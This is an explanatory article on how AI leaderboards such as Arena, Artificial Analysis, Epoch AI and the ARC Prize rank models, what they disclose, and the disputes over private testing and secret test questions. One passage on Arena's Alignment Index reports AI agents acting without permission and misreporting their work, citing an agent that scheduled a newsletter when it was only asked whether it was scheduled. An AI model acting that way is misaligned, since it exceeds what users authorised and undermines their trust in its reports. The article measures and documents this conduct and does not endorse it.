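# Reproducibility and Accountability of Privately Run AI Model Leaderboards

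## How AI leaderboards work

An AI leaderboard is a published ranking of AI models by score. Most of the models are large language models, programs that produce text or code in response to a written request (a prompt). The organisation that runs a leaderboard is its operator, and those that build the models are developers. Leaderboards come in three main kinds. Some rank models on a fixed benchmark, a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Composite indexes combine several benchmarks into one number. On arena-style leaderboards, people vote between two anonymous answers to the same prompt, and the operator turns the votes into ratings.

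Developers and AI labs consult Arena, the best-known voting leaderboard, before releases and product decisions, The Next Web (2026) reported. Arena says academic researchers and news outlets also cite its rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) adds that benchmarks shape research directions and funding. Comparisons between countries use similar evidence. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes from model performance that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has almost closed.

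Machine learning researchers have long ranked models on shared tests, and Arena also began as an academic project. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published its first table in *Chatbot Arena*, ranking nine models from about 4,700 votes one week after the site opened to the public. They worked in LMSYS, a collaboration of researchers at UC Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities. LMSYS became a non-profit corporation in September 2024. The voting site moved to its own address as LMArena and later became a company, now called Arena. It sells evaluations to model developers and, by its own account, has raised $150 million. Artificial Analysis, which runs the composite index described below, is also a company.

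### Fixed benchmarks

In a fixed benchmark, the operator gives every model the same questions, grades the answers and publishes the share that were correct. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, is a well-known early example. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a current one, gives a model 66 jobs to do on a computer's command line, and automated tests determine whether it completed each one. When answers can't be checked against a key, operators often use another language model to grade them. The scoring code is the software that puts the questions to the model, grades the answers and computes the score.

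Small choices in that software can move a score. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much, so a model may answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets the temperature to 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for "reasoning" models (those that work through a problem at length before answering), unless the developer recommends another value. The firm also repeats every question on some tests. On GDP.pdf, which tests whether a model can use long professional documents, the model attempts each of 100 tasks five times, and its score is the average of all 500 attempts.

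According to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024), fixed tests cost little and others can repeat them, but their questions rarely resemble the open-ended requests people make, and many complex tasks have no single right answer. Fixed tests also suffer from contamination. Developers train later models on text that includes the test questions or close copies, and those models then score well on material they have already seen. One remedy is a private holdout, a set of test items that the operator keeps secret. Artificial Analysis, for example, runs 657 unpublished tasks from AutomationBench, a test of office-software workflows.

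### Composite indexes

A composite index combines several benchmark results into one score, so readers do not have to compare separate tables. The operator runs the benchmarks, multiplies each result by a fixed weighting, and adds up the products. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine tests in four categories, with each category worth a quarter of the total.

| Category | Test | Task | Weighting |
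|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 tasks from simulated business projects | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 657 office-software workflows | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 100 questions on long documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 command-line jobs | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 scientific command-line jobs | 15% |
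| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 40 problems with computed answers | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 factual questions | 10% for accuracy, 5% for not giving false answers |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

The weighting can determine which model ranks higher. Suppose two models tie on everything except FrontierCode and HLE-Diamond. Model X scores 70% and 50% on those two tests, and Model Y scores 50% and 75%. Under the published weighting, X gets 10.5 + 5 = 15.5 points and Y gets 7.5 + 7.5 = 15, so X ranks higher. If the two weights were swapped, Y would rank higher, with 16.25 points to X's 14.5.

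Some components need converting before they can be added up. AA-Briefcase produces a rating rather than a percentage, based on head-to-head comparisons judged by language models. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from that rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 becomes 0.5 and earns 7.5 of the 15 available points. The firm also changes the mix of tests from time to time. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model scores, warns that a model's score can therefore shift between versions of the leaderboard even if the model has not changed.

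### One battle, from prompt to vote

On arena-style leaderboards, visitors ask their own questions and choose which of two answers they prefer, so there is no fixed question list or answer key. Chiang and colleagues chose this comparison over a mark out of ten because thousands of strangers would never apply the same marking scheme.

In a battle on Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, such as a request for a polite email declining a wedding invitation, and the platform picks two models to answer it. Their replies appear side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can vote immediately or continue the conversation until one model does better. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists four voting options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, then draws a new pair for the next prompt.

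Hiding the models' names keeps a famous model from winning votes by reputation. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the official ranking only if the voter cast it while the models were anonymous. Arena leaves out votes from the mode in which visitors choose the two models themselves. A battle measures which answer the voter prefers. The voter may well choose a warmer email over a more accurate one, and on many prompts has no means of checking which answer is correct.

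### From votes to ratings

The obvious way to rank models would be to count how often each one wins. Singh and colleagues explain why this misleads: a model that mostly met weak opponents would look better than an equal that mostly met strong ones. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every competitor one rating and takes the strength of its opponents into account. If models A and B have ratings sA and sB, then

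P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((sB − sA)/400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25. Because 10 to that power is about 0.56, A's probability of winning is 1/1.56, or 64%. A 10-point lead gives 51%, and a 400-point lead gives about 91%.

On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) held 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 1,527 and Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1,520, a gap that predicts a 51% win rate for the leader. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which Arena recommends to cost-conscious users, scored 1,481. Under the rating formula, the leader would win about 57% of battles against it. The leader typically costs five cents per task, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro costs one cent. A buyer might reasonably decide that the higher win rate is not worth the extra money, which would not be apparent from the ranks alone.

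The operator's software uses a method called maximum likelihood, which finds the ratings, for all the models at once, that make the recorded votes most probable. For example, if there are only two models, A might win 560 battles and B 280, with 160 ties. A tie counts as half a win for each side, so A has 640 wins out of 1,000, and the best-fitting gap is the 100 points worked out above. With hundreds of models, the same method links pairs that have never met. If A is rated 100 points above B and B is rated 100 above C, then A is rated 200 points above C and is predicted to win 76% of the time.

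Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 50 points to every model's rating would not change them. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call the scale factor of 400 and the added 1,000 "purely cosmetic". These constants put the ratings in the range familiar from chess. Other arenas have adopted the same scale, including *GeoArena* (2025), which ranks models on geographic reasoning.

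Arena first rated models with the Elo system used in chess, which updates ratings after every game, so recent games count more and the order of games affects the result. This suits human players, whose skill changes over time. LMSYS explained in a December 2023 blog post, *Chatbot Arena*, that it had dropped Elo because it had the full history of votes and most of the models did not change from month to month. It switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each competitor's strength as fixed and uses all the battles together, regardless of order, and found that this gave much more stable ratings.

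Arena has since added corrections to the basic formula. In May 2026, for instance, it began to count votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary one-model chats. Voters in those battles tended to favour the answer on the left, so the calculation now estimates and removes that advantage. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records the change.

### Confidence intervals

A rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so a different batch of voters would have produced a slightly different one. Operators express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range around the rating that Arena prints as "±". The usual level is 95%, which means that if the platform collected many new batches of votes and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the rating that an unlimited number of votes would give.

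More votes narrow the range, but halving it takes roughly four times as many. Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes. In the Arena text table of mid-November 2026, the top model had 1,526 ± 10 from 4,273 votes, and the runner-up had 1,522 ± 5 from 20,779. The runner-up's range, 1,517 to 1,527, lies entirely inside the top model's range, 1,516 to 1,536, so nobody could tell from those votes which model people preferred.

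For this reason Arena publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, running from the model's best possible rank to its worst. The best rank is one place below all the rivals whose entire intervals lie above the model's own. The worst assumes that the model's true rating is at the bottom of its interval and every rival's is at the top. In November, both leaders had a spread of 1 to 3. Further down, two models shared a rating of 1,485. The one with 43,925 votes had a spread of 13 to 34, and the one with 3,995 votes had a spread of 9 to 50.

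Wide spreads like this are common. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), a tournament between eleven combinations of AI model and coding tool, no two neighbours in the final order were statistically distinguishable at the 95% level. The interval also covers only chance variation in which votes came in. It does not account for differences between what voters want and what the reader wants, or for problems that arose before the votes reached the calculation.

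### Recomputing, re-running and accountability

Someone who doubts a ranking may have any of three separate things in mind.

Recomputing a ranking means deriving it again from the operator's own data and code, which checks the arithmetic. For a composite index, the calculation can be simple enough for a pocket calculator. Raschka uses the published weighting to break the Artificial Analysis index into category scores, with coding as 60% FrontierCode and 40% Terminal-Bench. Recomputing a voting leaderboard requires the list of battles and the ranking software. LMArena's ranking software, *Arena-Rank*, is free for anyone to download and includes a short example that turns a public set of votes into a top ten with 95% intervals.

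Re-running a ranking means testing the models again to see whether the scores match. An outsider needs the same questions, scoring code, settings and models to do this. The same models can be hard to get because many are available only as online services, and LMSYS cautions that these can change without notice.

LMSYS itself had to attempt a re-run in 2023, after the June version of OpenAI's GPT-4 rated 1,152, compared with 1,201 for the March version it had replaced. The June version might really have been worse, but the voters might also have changed over the summer, and the March version had never faced the newer models. LMSYS put the March version back online and collected 1,000 new votes, and it still performed strongly.

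Accountability concerns who has to explain a ranking, correct its errors and face the consequences of having published them. It is needed even when a ranking passes the other two checks. Agent Arena, Arena's leaderboard for models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, included a score for how well a model recovered from failed computer commands. In October 2026 Arena announced that its rules for spotting failures had flagged correct tests and empty searches as mistakes and had missed some real errors. Arena replaced the rules, and many models changed rank. An outsider who had recomputed the old score from Arena's records would have matched it exactly, and fresh sessions marked by the same rules would have carried the same faults. The correction depended on Arena looking for the problem and choosing to publish what it found.

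## What the main leaderboards disclose

Whether an outsider can recompute or re-run a ranking depends on whether the operator releases the scoring code, the test items, the weighting, and the raw results or votes. Accountability depends more on a dated log of changes, the rules for models the public cannot yet use, and a statement of who pays. None of the operators below publishes all seven in full. Arena comes first because it has rewritten its rules several times since 2024 and some of the older versions survive, so readers can compare its past and present promises.

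### Arena's code and votes

Arena publishes the software that computes its ratings and part of the data that goes into them. In *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy in force in October 2026, Arena describes the released data as "a fraction of the data collected from the platform" and concludes that anyone can use it to audit the leaderboard. It does not give the size of the fraction or explain how it chooses what to release.

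In 2025, LMArena made a firmer promise in its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which it has since replaced. It committed to releasing all the vote data behind the public leaderboard from 1 July 2025, so that others could reproduce the table. This data covered the identities of the two models and the vote. LMArena offered only a portion of the prompts and replies, where users had consented.

Both statements could be true, because votes take up very little space compared with prompts and replies. A company could release every vote and still release only a fraction of its data. But the October rules do not commit Arena to releasing every vote, and anyone who wants to recompute the table needs to know whether the public data includes all the votes.

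Under Arena's 2025 policy, a developer testing an unreleased model received the model's rating and samples of up to 20% of the votes. Arena now says it shares conversation data with such developers to help them improve their models, but it no longer states a limit.

### Arena's changelog

Arena has logged its method changes since 14 July 2025, when it recorded two filters on the votes. The first keeps a limited number of votes for the most common 0.5% of prompts and discards the rest, which removes about 10% of all votes. The second drops conversations in which a visitor tries to get a model to reveal its identity, for instance by asking its name, and these account for less than 4% of votes. On 23 July Arena recorded a new formula for its confidence intervals and a reweighting that gives battles less weight the more often they appear. It warned that the wider intervals would produce more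 ties.

These entries are good because a reader learns what changed, roughly how many votes were affected and which way the table would move. Other entries give less detail. In September 2025 Arena added a filter for voters with "statistically anomalous" patterns, but didn't give the threshold or the share of votes it removed. On 12 July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, and gave no reason. Outsiders can't tell from the log whether the model had changed, the earlier votes were faulty or there was some other cause.

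Arena's explanations can be quite revealing when it provides them, and the best example is its May 2026 entry on battles inside ordinary chats. Since March, Arena had been turning 10% of one-model chat sessions into battles. Besides the bias toward the left-hand answer, it found that a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model the visitor had just been talking to. Arena now estimates that advantage and subtracts it. Without the entry, nobody outside Arena could have known that the text ratings included votes from these battles.

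The later entries deal mostly with Arena's rankings of AI agents, which depend heavily on Arena's own definitions. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), an outside aggregator's copy of the log, records Arena's November changes to its Alignment Index, which measures how often agents act without permission or misreport what they did. Language models from several labs now read each sampled session, and Arena counts a failure when a majority of them agree. In one published example of the new rulings, a user asks whether the newsletter is scheduled yet and the agent schedules it. Arena counts this as an unauthorised action because a question is not an instruction. The changes generally raised measured failure rates, though Arena reports that the order of the models stayed broadly the same.

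Arena rewrote its conditions for listing a model between 30 April and 26 October 2026, but no log entry from those months mentions the change. The April policy had a "last updated" date and the October one does not, so an outsider who kept both copies can tell that the rules changed, but not on which day.

### Which models Arena lists

Arena normally lists a model only if the public can download its weights, pay to call it through an API, or use it through a chat service such as ChatGPT. A developer can launch a model on Arena first if it publicly promises to release the model within two weeks.

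Arena tests unreleased models separately from public ones. It shows an unreleased model to voters under an anonymous label, collects at least 1,000 votes, sends the result to the developer and removes the model. The developer may withdraw the model sooner and may test several private variants. If the developer later releases the model, Arena marks its score "preliminary" until it collects enough new votes. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not pause or stop the test, and it publishes the score whatever the result.

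Arena also limits how often hidden models appear. Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles are between two public models, so up to 80% can involve an unreleased model. The policy does not give a figure for the actual share.

Some of these rules followed complaints. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model that it had customised to please voters. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted Arena as responding that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that Arena was updating its policies "so this confusion doesn't occur in the future". The 2025 policy has no clause on such customisation. By April 2026 Arena required any developer using the early-launch route to confirm in writing that the tested model was identical to the one it would release. Critics quoted by Willison also believe their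 questions in November 2024 partly prompted a policy post that December, in which Arena committed to sampling models at a consistent rate.

### From April to October 2026

Most of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the text of 30 April, survives word for word in the October version. The differences that matter are these:

- Availability has to be global. In April a model had to be generally available "to the public", and in October "to the global public", with the same word added to the conditions for APIs and chat services. A model that its developer sells in one country only could have qualified in April. Unless its weights are open, it would now fail.
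- Arena admits only "first-party foundation models", which appears to mean models that come from the company that built them. The 2025 policy had let in third-party services, with a label, if they disclosed the models underneath and kept the service unchanged.
- In April a developer could choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Arena has dropped that sentence, though it has not added a ban.
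- In April Arena gave "new and/or leading public models" as examples of models that might appear in more battles than others. It still allows itself adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience", but without the example.
- Arena no longer names the software it uses to strip personal information from the data it shares.

The changes are modest. The first two put new demands on developers, and the last two give outsiders a little less information about what Arena itself does. Critics had complained about the extra battles for leading models, and the April text at least confirmed that Arena might arrange them.

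Private testing came through the rewrite unchanged. Arena argues that the system is fair because any developer may submit as many variants, public or private, as capacity allows, and that big labs submit more because they build more. In support, it disclosed that it had helped Cohere, a smaller developer, to test nine unreleased models from January 2025 onwards, two to three times as many as labs like xAI or OpenAI. That is a useful figure, and it became public because Arena was answering an accusation. Neither the April nor the October policy obliges Arena to publish such counts as a matter of course, or the scores of the variants a developer abandons. (Whether private testing inflates the published scores is a dispute of its own.)

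### How Artificial Analysis publishes its weighting

Arena's text ranking does not combine component tests, so it has no test weights to disclose. The operator of a composite index can also withhold the weights, and could then publish every test result and still leave outsiders unable to reproduce the total.

Artificial Analysis publishes the weight of each of the nine tests in version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, and of the tests in its narrower indexes for single professions. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, for example, 30% of the Finance & Accounting Index comes from the simulated business projects in AA-Briefcase and 25% from business questions in AA-Omniscience. The firm sets these weights by how often each ability comes up in real work in the field.

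Besides percentages, Artificial Analysis publishes prompts, limits on how many steps an agent may take, and, for one test outside the index, a list of several hundred software packages with their version numbers. It also names the language models that grade the answers. On AA-Briefcase, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each grade a fixed set of the pass-or-fail checks, so every ranked model has the same judge on a given check. For GDP.pdf, the long-document test, the firm explains that it extracts the text of each PDF itself, while Surge AI's original version sends the raw file, and that it uses a different judge from Surge. It warns readers not to compare the two sets of scores.

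Readers can partly check the published weighting. Raschka gives Mistral Large 4 a total of 26.0, with category scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. Each category counts for a quarter, so the total should be 104.2 / 4 = 26.05, which agrees to within rounding. However, Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating on the day it joins the index, while the rating displayed on the site can keep changing as new models arrive. A total calculated from the displayed rating may therefore differ slightly from the official one, so Raschka copies the totals from the firm.

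The firm issued eight versions of the index between June and November 2026, four of them in September. Some only replaced a judge or fixed a grading fault, but version 5.0, in October, gave 40% of the index's weight to tests that the previous version did not include. FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science received 15% each and HLE-Diamond received 10%. To make room, the firm dropped four tests worth a combined 35% and halved GDP.pdf from 10% to 5%.

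The version history records all of this, but its older entries are vaguer. For three versions in 2025, the only note on weighting is "Updated weightings". A reader who finds an index score from one of those versions in a news story cannot tell from the log how it was weighted.

### What Artificial Analysis keeps back

The test items are less open than the formula. Four of the nine tests (GDP.pdf, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond) have complete public task sets, and together they carry 40% of the weight. The other five are not fully public. The AutomationBench tasks are private, and so is the list of the 40 physics problems in the CritPt subset. Artificial Analysis offers a "Lite" example set for AA-Briefcase. When it revised AA-Omniscience, it dropped the 600 questions it had published from the first version. FrontierCode grades with "held-out tests", and Artificial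 Analysis links to an announcement for it but to no dataset.

Artificial Analysis has released Stirrup, the software in which models work through AA-Briefcase and FrontierCode. The firm's methodology has no rule on pre-release testing comparable to Arena's, and its treatment of availability is looser. Arena removes a model whose API goes offline within 30 days of launch. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 4.1 in June, it ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 60 points, noted that the model was "currently unavailable", and named Claude Opus 4.8, with 56, as the best model people could use. Keeping an unavailable model in the ranking with a note is arguably more informative than removing it, as long as the note appears wherever the score does.

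### Scale AI and Vals AI

Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, publishes its SEAL leaderboards on a hub that covers more than 20 tests and 100 models. According to Scale Labs, the hub uses both open-source datasets and private ones, which are meant to prevent overfitting (training a model to the test). The hub shows a margin of error beside most scores. It does not combine the scores into an overall index, so there is no weighting to disclose.

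SEAL's rule about which models may be ranked sets it apart. Testing a commercial model means sending the questions to its developer's servers, where the developer could keep them. So, by default, Scale AI accepts a model only if none of its developer's models has been prompted with those questions before. It may make an exception for a major launch if it thinks the risk is low, in which case it greys out the entry and notes the risk.

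Taken literally, the rule would give each developer one chance per test, but the hub seems to allow more. On MCP Atlas, which tests how well models use software tools, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranks one place below the company's Claude Fable 5.1, which is tagged "new". The newer entry may be one of the exceptions, or the rule may matter less on tests with public questions. The hub's front page doesn't explain which.

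Scale also runs a voting leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, which shows how the ranking changes with voters' country, education, profession, language and age. Scale can verify these details because the voters work on its Outlier platform, whereas Arena cannot because its voting is anonymous.

Vals AI, which tests models on legal, financial, tax and coding work, is more open about relying on secrecy than the other leaderboards here. The company explains in *About Vals* that it scores models on private holdouts. It has published Valkyrie, the framework that runs its evaluations, so outsiders can see the software but not the questions. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz adds in *Investing in Vals* that Vals limits the number of runs on its private sets.

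Vals AI's *Vals Index* combines six private tests and two public ones. The company says it weights each sector in proportion to its share of US GDP. This is easier to defend than percentages someone chose, because critics can look up the shares. It is less help to critics who want to check the underlying scores, since most of the tests are private.

### Epoch AI and the ARC Prize

The two non-profits publish far more of their raw results. Epoch AI, a research institute, runs a hub that combines its own test runs with scores it collects elsewhere. Readers can usually open a log of each of Epoch's own runs, which shows every exchange between the software and the model, how each answer was marked and how much text the model produced. They have to solve a CAPTCHA first, which keeps out bots that gather training data. Epoch also lets anyone download the scores and reuse them with credit.

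Epoch publishes task definitions for five tests and describes them as "extremely close" to the code it ran. It plans to tie every future run to an exact version of the code. Its logs are open with two exceptions. It publishes none for MATH Level 5 because of a copyright discussion, and for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, readers can see logs for only ten public questions.

An example from the hub shows why this much detail is useful. Anthropic reported 65% for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Epoch ran the same test 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch attributes the difference to settings but could not determine which ones, because publishers of benchmark scores often omit the prompt and temperature they used.

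Epoch discloses its funding in unusual detail. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, the largest being $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and can see the questions and solutions except for a holdout set. Epoch acknowledged that it had not communicated clearly enough about its relationship with OpenAI.

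The ARC Prize Foundation ranks models on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles meant to be new to whoever attempts them. Its policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, is the fullest of these leaderboards' policies after Arena's. The foundation's testing software is open source, and the foundation publishes model outputs, costs and individual task scores from its public testing. For the newest version of the puzzles, it also posts move-by-move replays of each attempt.

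The ARC Prize Foundation divides its tasks into public, semi-private and private sets. Anyone can download the public tasks. The foundation uses the semi-private set to rank commercial models, and the private set, which only a few trusted parties can access, to decide a prize competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the semi-private set for ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks and acknowledges some risk of leakage, because the tasks have already been sent to commercial APIs. The foundation requires developers to agree not to retain the data.

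ARC Prize Foundation also sets a deadline for unreleased models. It publishes the result no later than 30 days after the model's public release, and sponsors cannot ask for longer. This prevents a developer from releasing a model while hiding a bad score. But if the developer never releases the model, the deadline never takes effect, so the score can remain unpublished, as it can under Arena's rule.

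The foundation also makes commitments that the other operators do not. It names all its donors, who include AI labs. Staff and board members with an interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about testing it. Three outside academics review the policy, but not every result. If the foundation tests a model at several levels of reasoning effort and leaves one out, it promises to announce and explain the omission.

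### The record side by side

In the table, "not found" means that no statement by the operator was found, though one may exist. The table marks four well-known rankings "not checked", which is not a judgment about how open they are or about whether one of them, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, is still running.

| Operator | Scoring code | Test items | Weights of component tests | Raw results or votes | Log of changes | Rules for unreleased models | Stated funding |
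|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Open (Arena-Rank) | Visitors' own prompts, partly released | None in text ranking; not found for agent index | "A fraction" of its data | Yes, from July 2025 | Anonymous test, score to developer only | Investors; sells evaluations |
| Artificial Analysis | Partly open (Stirrup) | Four of nine tests fully public | Published in full | Not found | Yes, vague before 2026 | Not found | Not found |
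| Scale AI (SEAL) | Not found | Private and public | No combined score | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Epoch AI | Close copies for five tests | Public, except most of FrontierMath | Not found | Full logs, with two exceptions | Not found | Ranks only models it can run itself | Grants; large donors named |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Open | Public, semi-private and private sets | No combined score | Outputs and task scores from public testing | Not found | Publishes within 30 days of release | Donations, including from labs; all donors named |
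| Vals AI | Open framework (Valkyrie) | Six private tests, two public | Share of US GDP | Not found | Not found | Not found | Investors, including a16z |
| LiveBench, SWE-bench, Stanford's HELM, Open LLM Leaderboard | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, documents a newer kind of leaderboard attached to individual benchmark datasets. According to its *Hub documentation*, each entry shows its source, a link to the submission, and whether anyone has independently verified the score. Of the designs covered here, only this one provides a machine-readable verification label for each score.

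### What is open, what is closed

Code is the item operators give away most readily. Five of the six release at least some of it, including Vals AI, which keeps most of its questions secret. Weighting is open too, where there is a composite index and the operator has described it. Neither costs much to publish. Publishing the questions invites contamination, and every operator that relies on fixed tests holds some back. (Whether the secrecy protects the ranking or hides its faults is a separate argument.)

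Three of the six operators release some raw results. Epoch AI and the ARC Prize Foundation, both non-profits, show individual answers, at least on public questions, and Arena releases an unstated share of its data. No similar releases were found from the other three companies. The non-profits also name their donors, while the companies' funding is known mostly from investment announcements. Six operators are too few to support a general conclusion about non-profits and companies, and both non-profits still keep their most valuable questions private.

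The main leaderboards disclose least about the scores of models that are never released. None of the operators covered here commits to publishing these scores. Of these operators, only Arena and the ARC Prize Foundation have explicit rules on unreleased models, and both allow an abandoned model's score to stay private permanently.

The operators that state penalties apply them only to others. Arena removes a model from the leaderboard if its developer misses the two-week release deadline, cuts off access within 30 days or releases a model different from the one tested. The ARC Prize Foundation can remove a result, announce the removal and ban the party responsible, permanently if necessary.

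No operator was found to state a consequence for failing to disclose. The ARC Prize Foundation comes closest, since it publishes its policy so that others can "hold us accountable" and has outside academics to review it, but it does not say what would happen if it missed its 30-day deadline or left out a donor. Arena's rules no longer include its promise to release all of its leaderboard votes, and they did not require Arena to explain the change.

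## Five views of what a leaderboard owes the public

Operators, critics and reformers disagree about how much of a ranking has to be open, and to whom. Their arguments fall into five views, though some writers hold more than one. Most of the people making these arguments have a stake in the outcome. Arena sells evaluations, several of its best-known critics work for a company it ranks, and some of the people calling for more outside evaluation are employed by evaluation organisations.

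### Fresh votes correct errors

Arena's questions change with every visitor, so they don't become outdated as a fixed test's do. Two years after its first leaderboard, LMArena, as Arena was then called, said that about 70% of each month's prompts are fresh, so no developer can prepare for them, however many variants it tests. It also argued that unpaid voters are an advantage because they vote only when they care about the answer and include experts whom a labelling firm couldn't hire.

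Arena defends private previews as a service to the public. Developers normally test many versions of a model in-house before releasing one. On Arena, visitors can use those versions early, under codenames, and their votes influence which one the developer releases. In its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena treats choosing the best version as the purpose of this testing: "A good benchmark should help people find the best model."

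If a developer tests ten variants privately and releases the best, part of its score may be luck. Arena answers that voting continues after release, and the new votes should not repeat that luck. Suppose the winning variant's rating is 20 points too high after 2,000 votes. If the released model then collects 18,000 more, the early votes make up a tenth of the total and the error shrinks to about 2 points. This correction depends on the new votes arriving. Anyone who reads the ranking on launch day still sees the early score, and a news story written that day will still report it afterward.

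LMArena also argued for scoring only models that the public can use, because visitors can try them and judge whether their ranks seem right. They can't do that with a variant the developer has abandoned. This is probably the best argument against publishing every score, and it doesn't depend on how much luck affects the scores.

Arena says it shows some models more often than others because new models need votes quickly and visitors want to see the best ones. It now adds that its calculation reweights the votes, which it says keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling rates. It withholds full conversation logs for what its FAQ calls "privacy and methodological reasons", but the FAQ does not explain the methodological ones.

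### Every submitted score should be public

Singh and colleagues think that a developer who can withdraw a bad score is in effect editing the ranking. They accept private testing, which lets visitors try models in development, and the anonymous labels that unreleased models need. They object to best-of-N selection, in which a developer tests N variants and publishes only the highest score. Even if each test is fair, the published score will be too high on average because the developer kept the lucky result and dropped the unlucky ones. This gives the developer an advantage over a rival that enters only one model.

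Singh and colleagues also argue that Arena's data is a community resource, because unpaid volunteers write the prompts and cast the votes. A developer with many variants on the site (Meta had 27 before releasing Llama 4) collects far more of this data than a developer with one.

They see "no reasonable scientific justification" for letting a few developers choose which results to disclose, and call for five changes. The table compares each one with Arena's October 2026 policy.

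| Demand | What Singh and colleagues suggest | Arena's policy |
|---|---|---|
| End score retraction | Publish every result permanently, including those of private variants | Publishes scores only for models the public can use |
| Limit private variants | A published cap, for example three per developer at a time | No cap except the system's capacity |
| Remove models evenly | For example, retire the bottom 30% of each group: proprietary, open-weight and open-source | Reserves the right to retire models, with no quota by group |
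| Sample fairly | Return to the method Arena's founders proposed in 2024, which favours the pairs with the least certain results | Usually equal odds, with adjustments; reweights the votes |
| Disclose removals | A complete list of removed models | A public list of models retired from battles |

In its reply, Arena called some of the recommendations constructive. It promised to state publicly that every developer may test several variants, and to mark retired models. It also planned to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes came in, but only if more than ten models had been in private testing at once. The current policy is stricter in that it covers every model that began as a private variant, but it requires "enough" fresh votes without giving a number.

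Only the fifth demand has been adopted more or less in full. On the first, neither side has much room to compromise. Arena thinks nobody can check a score for an unreleased model, while Singh and colleagues think the unpublished scores make the published ones unreliable. A smaller step would be for Arena to state how many variants were tested for each released model. Readers could then discount the winning variant's score without seeing the other scores.

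The critics disclose that Singh and several co-authors work for Cohere, which had submitted models to Arena. The study began when they noticed that Cohere's Aya Expanse seemed to appear in fewer battles than proprietary models did. Cohere could gain from the reforms, although the same rules would bind it too. The critics are also fairly generous about motive, suggesting that the problems may have built up gradually through a series of design choices and concessions to large developers.

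### Open procedures, closed questions

Defenders of secret tests think contamination is nearly unavoidable once the questions are public. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of how well benchmarks measure what they claim to, describes contamination as likely even when developers act in good faith. It recommends that every benchmark withhold some items from the public.

Esposito and Zhang (2026) make the most developed case for this view in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. They use a formal model to argue that publishing questions still in use makes a test useless sooner, while publishing the procedure makes the operator accountable without harming the test. They conclude that operators should keep those questions secret but explain who governs the test, how they produce questions and choose the experts who write them, how they check for contamination, and when they retire questions that have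 become too easy.

Cost strengthens the argument. Once models can answer most questions, only the hardest ones separate the leaders, and few people can write those. Each leaked question is therefore expensive to replace. (The paper's evidence that such experts are scarce comes from micro1, a company that recruits them.)

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, compare AI tests with the SAT and the bar exam. Candidates don't see the questions in advance, and most people think this makes the exams fairer. People trust these exams because they are supervised, taken under identical conditions and regularly renewed. Wohnig and colleagues want AI models tested the same way, with each question published once it is retired so that anyone can check it for errors or bias.

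They also respond to objections. Researchers need open questions to find out why a model fails, so retired questions would serve as a practice set. A secret test might favour one company's methods, so a board drawn from several institutions, with rotating members, would oversee it and publish statistics on topics and difficulty. They suggest that a neutral body such as NIST, the US standards agency, could host the system, funded by fees and public money. They concede that developers would get slower feedback, but think the more reliable results justify the delay.

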